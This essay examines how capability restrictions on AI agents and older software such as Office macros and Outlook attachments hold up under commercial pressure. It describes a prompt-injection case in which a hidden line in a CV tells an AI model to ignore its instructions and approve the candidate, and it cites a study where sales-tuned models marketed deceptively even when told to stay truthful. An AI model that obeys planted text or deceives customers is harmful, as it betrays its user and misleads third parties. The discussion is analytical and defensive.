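# How durable are capability restrictions on AI products under commercial pressure?

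## What is a capability restriction, and when has one lasted?

A capability restriction stops a product from doing something it could technically do. The restriction may come from the vendor or from a platform owner, meaning a company whose operating system, browser or store can constrain other companies' products. For example, some phones refuse programs from outside the official store, and some spreadsheet programs will not run code in a file from the internet. Software companies have often shipped a feature that let a document, a web page or a memory stick start a program, then restricted it after attackers exploited it, sometimes years afterwards. Companies that sell AI systems now face similar decisions about products that run commands, use people's accounts and act on websites. A restriction usually has a downside for the company, because customers wanted the feature, so whether it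 lasts depends on business as well as engineering.

### Macros, scripts, plugins and agents

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Microsoft describes it as a series of commands that automates a repeated task. For example, an office manager might click a button in the monthly expenses spreadsheet to run a macro that sorts the rows and adds up the totals. Anyone who receives the spreadsheet also receives the macro, and Microsoft warns that some macros introduce viruses or other malicious software. A script is a short program that a browser or mail program reads and runs without installation. When a web form reports that a phone number is missing a digit, a script in the page has probably counted the digits. A plugin is code from another company that runs inside a host program. For years, people needed one to watch video in a browser.

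An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. Asked for a dentist's appointment, a chatbot explains how to book one, while an agent opens the clinic's website, compares the free slots with the user's calendar and makes the booking. The distinction is not sharp, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a working test to decide which products to catalogue. A system had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through several steps (in practice, at least three uses of a tool without step-by-step instructions), change things in its environment, and handle vague requests across different tasks. Thirty products met these conditions and some further ones about reach and availability.

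Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an AI system obeys text planted in a page, file or message as if its user had written it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses an AI model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model complies. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) had already described this indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker has no direct access to the system, and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat.

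The weakness arises because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process separates words to obey from words to assess, whereas a database can keep commands and stored data apart. David C therefore thinks the flaw may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to put firm limits on what the system can do. This is an argument for capability restrictions, because if nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore a planted instruction, the possible damage depends on what the agent can do.

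### Six forms of restriction

Suppose a company builds an AI assistant that reads a user's email and could also send messages. The table lists six ways to restrict sending, from strongest to weakest. A default setting is the behaviour a user gets without changing anything, and an override is any step by which a user or administrator lifts a restriction, once or permanently.

| Form | The email assistant | What the user must do to have it send mail |
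|---|---|---|
| Never shipped | The company could add sending and leaves it out; the assistant reads mail and writes drafts | Paste the draft into a mail program |
| Removed | The assistant used to send mail; an update took the function away | Paste the draft, or hold on to an old version |
| Blocked with no user override | The function exists, but the company or an employer's administrator keeps it off | Persuade whoever holds the switch |
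| Off by default | Sending waits behind a switch in the settings | Turn the switch on, once |
| Allowed after a prompt | The assistant shows each message and waits for approval | Click "Allow" each time |
| On by default with an opt-out | The assistant sends without asking; a setting stops it | Nothing |

The ranking is based on how much stands between a user and a sent message, and its middle order is only approximate. A sending function that is off by default poses no risk to people who never turn it on, but once someone does, nothing checks the messages that follow. A permission prompt, which asks for the user's approval before the software takes an action, appears every time. It protects only people who read it, and after many prompts some people approve without reading (approval fatigue). So a company that turns sending on for everyone and adds a prompt has weakened the restriction for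 users who had left sending off and strengthened it for users who had already turned it on.

One product can apply several forms of restriction at once. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks even before it reads from a connected app, to "Allow all actions". Settings in between let it read and take low-risk actions without asking. When an approval card appears, a user can allow the single action or, on some personal accounts, choose "Always allow". OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" in workspaces managed by an employer, so employees may have to approve each email ChatGPT sends.

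### Four measures of durability

People who study legislation have found it awkward to measure durability by the obvious standard, how long a restriction stayed in force. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on climate policy, notes that there is no accepted minimum age for a durable policy, although scholars often use one electoral cycle. A book on the US Congress by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead suggests a stricter threshold. According to a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, they found that a law's chance of repeal rises for about a decade after it is signed, and that much older laws are rarely repealed. The current generation of AI agents is too new for any restriction on it to have lasted a decade.

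A limit's age also doesn't show how much it still covers after exceptions. Political scientists use the word drift for a rule that keeps its wording while its effect changes. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) gives the example of the US federal tax on machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns. Congress set it at $200 in 1934, a prohibitive sum worth more than $4,000 in 2023 money, and had not changed the figure by 2023. Software limits drift when the product grows around them. A rule that an assistant must ask before it sends email covers less of what the assistant can do once it can also post in chat rooms and share files, unless the company extends the rule. Exceptions narrow a limit faster than drift does. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. Actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance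 when a database entry changes, can run in the background without it.

Judging whether a restriction has lasted also means looking at how much use takes place under it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that cuts off live web access, Agent Mode and live connections to other services, among other things, so that a prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. The setting is strict for an AI product, but it is optional. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, and says that most users do not need it. Lockdown Mode could therefore remain in ChatGPT unchanged for decades and still have little effect on how most people use the product.

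The remaining measure is whether the limit's replacement protected people as well as the limit did. *The Quest for Durability* distinguishes a policy's instruments from its goals and outcomes, and the same distinction applies to capability restrictions. For example, a permission prompt is an instrument whose goal is to prevent messages from being sent against the account owner's wishes. A company can remove the prompt and still meet that goal if something else prevents those messages.

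The removal of a restriction should count as a failure of durability only if the protection it gave is lost too. Web security offers an example. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. David C recounts that these attacks peaked around 2010 and then became rare as better defaults and methods spread. One such method, the parameterised query, prevents a database from treating a visitor's text as a command. Suppose a website had banned apostrophes from its forms to block these attacks. After adopting parameterised queries, it could lift the ban without exposing anyone. If it had lifted the ban earlier because customers called O'Brien were complaining, the change would have looked the same from outside but left the database open to attack.

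Telling the two apart requires evidence about the new safeguard, and the vendor often judges that evidence itself. For example, OpenAI labels certain network features "Elevated Risk" and says it will remove the label once it determines that security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk. A drop in attacks on the restricted feature would not be enough to show that the safeguard works, because attackers may have switched to another route (displacement).

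Anthropic's assistant, Claude, provides a real example of how the measures work together. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* stated that Claude could search users' email but could not create or modify it. By July 2026, Claude could write drafts. In August, according to Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, it gained the ability to send emails, and users had to approve each one unless they chose to waive this step. By late November, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* described an Auto mode that can send emails without the user's approval unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval.

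The ban on sending did badly when measured by time in force, because it was gone within eight months of that December help page. How much email still goes out under human approval depends on how many people use Auto mode, which Anthropic does not report. The company warns that the automated check used in place of approval can miss risky actions. A person clicking "Allow" can miss them too, so which check works better depends on how carefully people read what they approve. Business customers kept a stronger restriction throughout, since an owner must switch the connection on before any employee can use it, and now also decides whether employees may skip approval.

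### Where commercial pressure comes from

Commercial pressure means the business reasons to loosen a restriction or never impose it. Rivals' features are the most visible of these reasons. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a test in June 2026 in which ChatGPT sent an email after one click on "Allow" and Google's Gemini, asked to do the same, could not. The article presents the difference as an advantage for ChatGPT, which could lead readers to choose it over Gemini.

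Complaints from paying customers push in the same direction. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, is an example of this kind of complaint. It comes from someone who uses ChatGPT to update a project list and has to approve the same harmless edit every time. Among other things, the post asks for a way to allow bulk updates for the next thirty minutes. The request is reasonable, but granting it to everyone would create a lasting exception to the approval prompt.

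Outside developers have a stake because they build on what a product allows. A firm that sells invoicing software made of spreadsheet macros loses a working product when the vendor blocks macros. Many agent developers already depend on outside tools in this way. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other companies' tools, so a tighter rule about tools can affect many businesses at once. Developers can also sell a way round the limit. Dash (2026), in *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude*, called Claude's own Gmail connection "practically useless" because it could not send, and recommended Composio, a product that could. This is marketing, but it points to a real difficulty, because Anthropic's limit was still formally in force that July even though customers could get past it.

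Finally, vendors have their own growth targets. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* (September 2026) advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. It also lists legal liability and damaged trust among business customers as consequences of a failure, so fewer restrictions are not always in investors' interest.

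### What the case record leaves out

Most of what we know about how long restrictions last comes from individual cases, and cases tend to become famous because something went wrong. For example, a virus that spreads through email attachments leads to news stories and years of retrospectives. Never shipping a feature is the strongest form of restriction but also the hardest for an outsider to observe, because a feature that was left out and that nobody missed leaves no record.

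Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly such a record can mislead. Scholars had concluded that repressing labour unions helped growth because governments in fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil kept unions weak. Their studies had left out many slow-growing countries that also repressed unions. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for unions that were illegal or wholly under government control, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative.

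The same mistake is easy to make with software. Someone who studies only features that were restricted after a scandal will find a scandal before every restriction, and may decide that nothing else leads vendors to restrict features. That sample leaves out features that caused scandals but stayed unrestricted, and features that vendors restricted early, before any scandal. Policy research has tended to make the opposite mistake. *The Quest for Durability* criticizes this research for starting with the most durable policies and working backwards, which reveals little about policies that governments adopted and then failed to sustain.

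Databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap. They rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported events and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of its own 1,901 incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a raw count combines how readily people report harm, how widely a system is used, and how often each use causes harm. If the count falls after a vendor restricts a feature, the restriction may have worked, people may have used the feature less, or reporters may have lost interest.

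A long period without incidents is also ambiguous, because the restriction may have stopped every attack or may never have been tested by an attacker. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one can observe a system failing but can never observe that it is secure, since the attack may not have come yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not establish that the password was safe.

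Researchers can use a better design when the full list of cases is public. *How long do policy changes matter* takes referendums held in a subset of US states since 1900, follows all those that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, and compares the ones that passed with the ones that failed. Nobody can draw up an equivalent list for software, because companies rarely publish the restrictions they considered and rejected. Geddes accepts, however, that a sample chosen for its outcome can still explain differences among the cases inside it. The histories of macros, plugins and agents can therefore help explain why one limit arrived sooner or held better than another, but they cannot show how often restrictions last.

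## Why would competition weaken a restriction?

Anderson (2001) argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives are at least as much to blame for insecure software as technical problems such as weak access controls and poor testing. His first example was fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to show that the bank was wrong, which was nearly impossible, so banks there grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. US banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

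Anderson concludes that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. This is often true of capability restrictions. For example, the company that makes a spreadsheet program decides whether it may run code, but its users can lose their files if that code is malicious.

### Early release and other people's losses

Software markets give vendors a further reason to leave features open. A program gains value as more people use it (a network effect), because colleagues can exchange files and other companies write add-ons for it. The first copy may cost millions to produce and the next almost nothing. Customers who have stored years of work in a program also find it expensive to leave. Markets like this tend to end up dominated by one company, so a vendor that arrives late with a safer product may find few customers left to win. Anderson sums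 up the resulting approach with the quote "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

A growing platform also has to attract outside developers, and restrictions make their work harder. Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses in the 1990s, had access controls that could limit what each program did. Most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed equally dangerous services, so the controls often made no difference. Anderson considers this predictable, because compulsory security would have made Windows less attractive to the developers whose programs brought in customers.

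Customers don't always push vendors to keep a restriction. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and an email assistant can create one. If a planted instruction makes it send fraudulent messages to everyone in the address book, the contacts lose money, and the vendor and the account's owner may not have to compensate them.

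### Buyers who cannot judge safety

Even customers who would pay for their own safety must be able to tell which products are safe. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show that bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. In Anderson's simple numerical version, a market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so buyers find that they are getting only lemons, and the price falls to $1,000.

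The result is harsher in Akerlof's own model, where no cars sell even though every sale could leave both sides better off. Quality varies evenly from worthless upwards, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. Suppose the price is $1,000. Only people who value their cars below $1,000 will offer them, so the average car on sale is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse to pay $1,000. The same happens at any lower price, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and the average value falls again.

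The safety of an AI agent, like the quality of a used car, is hard for a buyer to inspect. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare it to the safety of aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate, and add that even developers struggle to explain what a neural network does. A capability restriction is arguably harder to sell than a good used car, because a buyer soon notices the missing feature but may never notice an attack the restriction prevented.

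Some experiments suggest that people rate AI systems lower for visible caution. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied when an AI system declined to answer than when it made up an answer. Explaining the refusal helped, but refusals still scored lower. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to win over simulated customers. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and the models marketed deceptively even when told to stay truthful.

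### Two vendors and one risky feature

An invented example shows how lost customers and shifted costs combine. Vendors A and B sell similar AI agents, and each earns 1,000 in revenue, 10 from each of its 100 users. Each must decide whether to let its agent run commands without asking the user. If only one vendor restricts this feature, it loses 20 users and 200 in revenue to the other. A vendor that leaves the feature open faces a 10% chance of an incident that causes 5,000 of harm, so the expected harm is 500. The vendor bears part of that harm through refunds, legal claims and lost reputation, and other people bear the rest.

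| Choices | Earnings if a vendor bears 20% of the harm it causes (100) | Earnings if it bears 50% (250) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | A 1,000, B 1,000 | A 1,000, B 1,000 |
| A opens, B restricts | A 1,100, B 800 | A 950, B 800 |
| A restricts, B opens | A 800, B 1,100 | A 800, B 950 |
| Both open | A 900, B 900 | A 750, B 750 |

If each vendor bears 20% of the expected harm from its own feature, A earns 100 more by opening the feature than by restricting it, whether B restricts (1,100 against 1,000) or opens (900 against 800). B faces the same figures, so both open it and earn 900 each, when they would have earned 1,000 each by both restricting it. Other people bear another 800 of expected harm, which neither vendor has a financial reason to consider. If each vendor bears 50%, it earns 50 more by restricting the feature whatever its rival does, so both keep the restriction without an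 agreement.

The vendor would do better to restrict the feature if it bore more than 40% of the expected harm, because its part would then exceed the 200 it would lose in departing users. If its share stayed at 20%, restricting would be better only if fewer than 10 users left. The example leaves out the feature's value to its users and assumes that the expected harm stays the same when a vendor gains users.

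### How readily users leave

There are few real figures for how many users a restriction drives away. The closest evidence concerns refusals, where a model declines a request, rather than features that a vendor has switched off. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the effect of a refusal by comparing what users did after a language model refused a request with what users did after it answered a nearly identical request in another conversation.

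Thirteen of the comparisons, each covering one model in one collection of conversations, were precise enough to interpret. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Comparisons that ignore what users asked could greatly overstate the effect. With Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev accounted for their requests. The study measured whether people continued a conversation, not whether they cancelled an account, and many of them were enthusiasts or testers.

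*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey about movement between AI chat products, with participants recruited mostly through technology forums. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% used at least two products. Content policy was the highest-rated reason for choosing Grok, xAI's chatbot, though only 26 people rated it. Across all products, complaints about censorship ranked second to complaints about made-up answers. About a fifth of the 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. That happens to match the share who leave in the example, but what people say about a price rise is weak evidence of what they would do about a missing feature.

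If most users already keep a second product open, Anderson's argument about lock-in applies less well to chatbots than it did to Windows. Customers can quickly leave a vendor whose product is restrictive or insecure. Lock-in may be stronger for agents, since a product that holds someone's passwords, files and settings is harder to replace.

The design of a restriction matters too. Zheng, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants judge different ways of handling a sensitive request. Giving general information without the actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. An assistant that writes an email but leaves the user to send it makes a similar compromise, and might lose far fewer customers than one that won't help with email at all.

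### Cooperation between rivals

When both vendors open the feature, they are in what Askell and colleagues call a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company expects to gain by defecting. Their paper, written when all of them worked at OpenAI, covers responsible development in general, including testing and delayed releases, but the reasoning also applies to a single restriction. They argue that drug companies, for whom being first is also valuable, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customer pressure make them pay for more of the harm. In the example, that would mean moving from the 20% column to the 50% column. They consider these forces weaker in AI, partly because buyers know less and partly because much of the harm reaches third parties.

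They also list five conditions that help rivals cooperate. One is trust that the other company will cooperate too. The other four concern payoffs, given here with the figures from the 20% column. Cooperation is easier if a company earns a lot when both restrict (1,000), doesn't lose too much when it restricts alone (800), gains little extra when it opens alone (1,100) and clearly does badly when both open (900). Trust would not be enough here, because A earns 100 more by opening even if it is certain that B will restrict.

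Competing repeatedly can give a vendor a reason to keep a restriction. Suppose A opens the feature this year and B follows next year. A gains 100 once, then earns 100 less in every later year than if both had held back. A patient vendor would keep the restriction as long as it expected B to respond this way. Askell and colleagues therefore expect repeated contests to be easier to solve than single ones. Rivals can detect a lifted restriction more easily than a cut in safety testing, since a new feature is visible on the day it appears. Vendors can't simply agree to withhold features, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Some AI companies' safety frameworks instead contain clauses that depend on what rivals do.

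*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave in such a contest. In the experiment, 338 participants played technology companies in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The company that got furthest won a prize. Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that a winner would lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

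The researchers had predicted safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Unplanned analyses showed that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also tended to encourage Unsafe play. If companies behave like this, one vendor dropping a restriction could lead its rivals to do the same. The evidence is only suggestive. Every participant had a rival, so nobody knows how the same people would have played without one. They also risked only their own earnings, whereas a software vendor can put other people at risk.

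### How competition can protect a restriction

Akerlof described ways that a market with poorly informed buyers can avoid collapse. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the product and perhaps avoiding the company's other products. A vendor with many future sales to lose therefore bears part of the harm even if no court makes it pay. In the example, a large enough loss of reputation would push the vendor's share of the harm above 40%. But reputation works better after a failure than before one, because customers give a vendor little credit for attacks that didn't happen.

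A large buyer, such as a bank that wants an AI agent for thousands of employees, can pay specialists to attack the product before signing a contract. According to Anderson, it matters who runs the test. Under the Orange Book, an early US scheme for rating computer security, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid for the evaluation, which gave them a reason to shop around for the most lenient laboratory. Demand from careful buyers may help explain why ChatGPT and Claude give employers stricter approval controls than individuals get.

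Other companies' carelessness can hurt platform owners. If a plugin lets a virus in through the browser, many users will blame the browser. The browser's maker then has a reason to restrict the plugin, and gives up less revenue by doing so than the plugin's maker would. Some platform restrictions also bring in money. Anderson reports, citing a company that sold authentication chips, that some printers dropped from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch when they detected a rival's toner cartridge. Such a limit can last for years without protecting anyone, so the fact that a platform owner's restriction has lasted is poor evidence that safety motivated it.

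Competition can even lead firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives this result from a mathematical model in which competing firms, such as travel agencies, build services on one provider's language model. The firms pay when the system misbehaves, for instance by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. A firm that prevents such accidents lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals. Each firm therefore spends on safety partly to win those sales, which are no gain to the industry as a whole.

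The company that supplies the language model may still spend too little on safety, because it negotiates a fee with each firm and captures only part of the benefit. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety spending by shrinking the profits that a safer product would bring. Tsoy's favourable result is compatible with Anderson's pessimistic conclusion, because the first depends on firms paying for their accidents and the second on somebody else paying. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic harm. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety work never makes the product less useful, so the favourable result may not hold for a restriction that removes a feature customers want.

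Vendors can try to pass that test by advertising the restriction, as OpenAI does when it offers Lockdown Mode to organisations with sensitive data. But a careless vendor can advertise safety too, so the lemons problem returns for buyers who cannot check the claim.

### What each account predicts

The histories of macros, plugins and agents can help distinguish these explanations, because each explanation implies something different about when a restriction appears and when it weakens.

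| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early release | Vendors leave features open while a market is new, and restrict them once customers find it hard to leave | A vendor restricts a popular feature while still fighting for market share |
| Harm falls on others | Restrictions arrive when the vendor starts to pay for the harm, even if the harm began years earlier | A vendor restricts a feature while other people still bear nearly all the cost |
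| Buyers cannot judge safety | Restrictions last in products for buyers who can test them, and fade from consumer products | Consumers with no means of testing choose the stricter product |
| Rivals race | One vendor loosens a restriction and its competitors follow; a limit that binds all of them holds | A vendor keeps a restriction while losing many users to a more permissive rival |
| Reputation protects safety | Vendors tighten limits after public failures and keep them without outside compulsion | Vendors suffer public failures, leave the feature open and keep their customers |

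Some events will fit more than one row. A vendor that restricts a feature after a scandal may fear for its reputation or face new legal costs, and the order of events can help show which. If two rivals drop the same permission prompt within a few weeks, they may be responding to competition, or both may have found a better safeguard.

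## What finally restricted Office macros and email scripts?

The first virus to spread in Word documents appeared in 1995, and Microsoft took almost 27 years after that to block macros by default in files from the internet. It restricted its email program, Outlook, much faster. In June 2000, less than 15 months after the Melissa virus spread through Outlook, Microsoft released an update that stopped people from opening programs sent as attachments. Customers complained about both restrictions, but Microsoft kept them. Because the vendor and many of the customers were the same, comparing the two cases can help explain why the macro restriction took so much longer.

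### From Concept to Melissa

Before 1995, viruses attached themselves to programs, and people had little reason to fear a document. That September, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported on Concept, a virus written in Word's own macro language. It made documents difficult to save but otherwise did little damage, and fewer than 0.5% of the Word users who called Microsoft for help had trouble with it. A Microsoft product manager still called it "a wake-up call" because the same thing could happen to many other applications. Microsoft had already spread the virus by accident on a CD-ROM it sent to hardware makers for testing Windows 95.

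Office 97 added a warning that asked users whether to enable a document's macros. Virus writers kept writing macro viruses, and by 1998 the US Department of Energy knew of more than 1,000 for Word and other products.

The Melissa virus arrived in March 1999 as a Word document attached to an email that read "Here is that document you asked for", usually from someone the recipient knew. According to CERT/CC (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of security incidents, the virus ran if the recipient opened the document and allowed its macros to run. It lowered Word's security settings so that no warning would appear next time, then mailed itself to the first 50 entries in each Outlook address book it could read and infected the template that Word uses for new documents. The first confirmed reports came on a Friday. By Monday, Melissa had reached more than 100,000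 computers, and one site had received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes, according to a CERT/CC FAQ published that May.

As far as CERT/CC knew, the Melissa virus exploited no new flaw. It relied on Word running macros and Outlook letting other programs send mail, both of which Microsoft had designed them to do. Microsoft therefore had to restrict a feature or leave users to protect themselves, because there was no programming error to correct. At first it left most of the choice to users. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Microsoft Patches Outlook for Better or Worse* (2000) reports that the company responded to Melissa with tools for detecting rogue macros and settings customers could adjust.

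### ILOVEYOU gets past a warning

In the summer of 1999, after a second outbreak, Explore.Zip, Microsoft released an optional Outlook update with a stronger warning. KC Lemson, who tested Outlook's handling of attachments, tells the story in Microsoft's *The history of attachment security in Outlook, part 1*. When someone tried to open a risky type of attachment, a dialog warned that the file might contain a virus and made them save it to disk before opening it. Microsoft's *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update* described the extra step as "simply an extra chance to consider the safety of the attached file". Word and Excel documents did not trigger the dialog, so it would not have appeared for Melissa.

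ILOVEYOU followed in May 2000. It was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and it spread mainly as a script attached to emails. By 8 May, CERT/CC (2000) had received reports of more than 500,000 affected computers at over 650 sites. The worm also hit Microsoft, where Lemson kept every copy that colleagues' computers sent her and checked which version of Outlook had sent it. Many came from the version with the warning, so the Outlook team concluded that the warning had failed and that they needed "something more drastic".

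The team was probably right, but Lemson's evidence has two weaknesses. ILOVEYOU's file name ended in .vbs, and Microsoft's instructions for the 1999 update list .vbs among the types that trigger the warning but later state that .vbs files open as they did before. If the second statement is correct for some versions, some of Lemson's colleagues may never have seen a warning. Her collection also leaves out anyone who read the warning and deleted the message, because those people's computers sent her nothing.

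### The three parts of the Outlook update

Microsoft (2000) announced a much stricter update on 15 May, a week after CERT/CC's count. The update addressed three things that Lemson's team had identified as necessary for ILOVEYOU and Melissa: a user who could open the attachment, a way to find addresses, and a way to send copies of the virus through Outlook.

Outlook would now block more than 35 types of attachment that could run code, including programs and scripts. According to InternetNews' *Experts Applaud Microsoft's Security Moves*, users could not override the block. Lemson recalls that the team wanted to list every dangerous file type found on a typical Windows computer, but didn't want another software company to sue Microsoft for blocking its files. Administrators could also use a milder category, in which people had to save a file to disk before opening it. Microsoft's *OL98* shows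 that the company left this category empty by default.

The next part of the update protected email addresses. If another program tried to read them through Outlook, the user had to approve it in a dialog that defaulted to "No". The update covered every route to an address that the team could find in Outlook, not just the address book, because Explore.Zip had spread by replying to messages in the inbox and a program could also search old messages for addresses. Someone copying contacts to a handheld organiser could grant access for up to ten minutes instead of answering a prompt for each address.

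Finally, the update slowed automatic sending. When a program tried to send a message, Outlook displayed another dialog, whose "Yes" button did not work for the first five seconds. A malicious program might press the button itself, but it would have to wait again for each message. Sending 500 messages one at a time would take at least 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Previously, a worm could have sent hundreds of copies before its victim had time to react. Unlike an ordinary permission prompt, the delay gave some protection even if nobody read the dialog.

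Microsoft also restricted scripts inside emails, which Outlook would run when a message was formatted like a web page. The update moved Outlook into Windows' "Restricted" security zone, which turned off most of these scripts. Users could change this setting back, so the restriction was weaker than the attachment block.

### Backlash and acceptance

The first version broke many things that customers relied on. Enterprise Systems Journal listed problems with mail merge from Word, with sending documents round an office for comments, and with synchronising Palm and Windows handhelds. Customers could undo the update only by removing and reinstalling Office. The head of a public relations firm was "not sure" they wanted the problem fixed if this was the solution. Analysts at Gartner, a research firm, complained that Microsoft had made Outlook more secure but less useful as a platform for other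 companies' software.

Within a week, Microsoft promised tools that would let administrators choose which attachments to block and when the warnings should appear, though it kept the restrictions. Lemson, who had expected the trouble, writes that she never understood how anyone thought they could release the update without such controls. Microsoft's *Administrator information about the Outlook E-mail Security update* explains that the controls worked only for people whose mail went to a mailbox on Exchange Server, Microsoft's mail system for organisations. Everyone else got the strictest version, which the company called "lock-down mode", so large employers could relax the restrictions but home users could not.

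Concern for its reputation explains Microsoft's decision to restrict Outlook better than financial liability alone. An analyst quoted by Enterprise Systems Journal put the damage from ILOVEYOU at more than $15 billion. Such estimates are rough, but almost all of the cost fell on Microsoft's customers and other people. In an interview that Microsoft (2000) published with the update, Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office division, was asked whether Outlook was more vulnerable than other email programs. He denied it, and called the decision to reduce functionality "an unprecedented step". According to Lemson, the team knew virus writers would find other methods, and wanted to make sure that the next outbreak "wasn't Outlook's fault".

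When Microsoft included the update in a collection of Office fixes in November 2000, many people and organisations skipped the whole collection, according to ITPro Today's *Office 2000 SP3*. But new versions of Outlook left them less choice. Daily (2003) explained in *Relaxing Outlook 2002 Attachment Security* that Outlook 2002 and Outlook 2003 blocked the attachments by default. Bill Gates's memo to staff putting security ahead of new features cannot account for this change, because Outlook 2002 went on sale in 2001, months before he sent it.

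The list of blocked file types also grew. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* lists 71, about twice as many as in 2000. At the same time, Microsoft let individual users of Outlook 2002, and later of Outlook 2000, unblock a file type by editing the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. Few people would do this by accident or because an email told them to, but determined users could get around the restriction.

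Lemson remembers that outside experts nicknamed the update "the HELL patch" and made badges showing the dialog in flames. By 2004 she could not imagine a customer working without some form of attachment blocking. She helped build the update, but the spread of the default supports her view. People could also exchange programs through shared network folders and websites, as Sinofsky had suggested, although this took more effort than sending an attachment.

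Virus writers had alternatives to Outlook too. Lemson's team held a contest to write programs that could send email without Outlook, and hers took about ten minutes and 11 lines of code. A virus running on someone's computer could collect addresses from saved web pages and send its own mail. The address and sending restrictions therefore lost much of their value, but the attachment block still helped because it kept the virus from starting.

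### How "Enable Content" weakened the macro default

Outlook still delivered Word and Excel documents, so protection against their macros depended on Office's own settings. *Macro Pest Control* (Lagadec, 2017) traces how the defaults changed. In the table, an unsigned macro is one without a digital signature identifying its publisher.

| Version | Default treatment of a macro | What the user must do to run it |
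|---|---|---|
| Word 6.0 and Word 95 | Runs it | Nothing |
| Office 97 | Asks before opening the document | Choose to enable macros |
| Office 2000, XP and 2003 | Disables unsigned macros | Lower the security level in a menu |
| Office 2007 | Disables macros and shows a warning | Click twice |
| Office 2010 to 2016 | Disables macros and shows a warning | Click "Enable Content" once |
| Current Office on Windows, for files from the internet | Blocks macros | Find the file's Properties and select "Unblock" |

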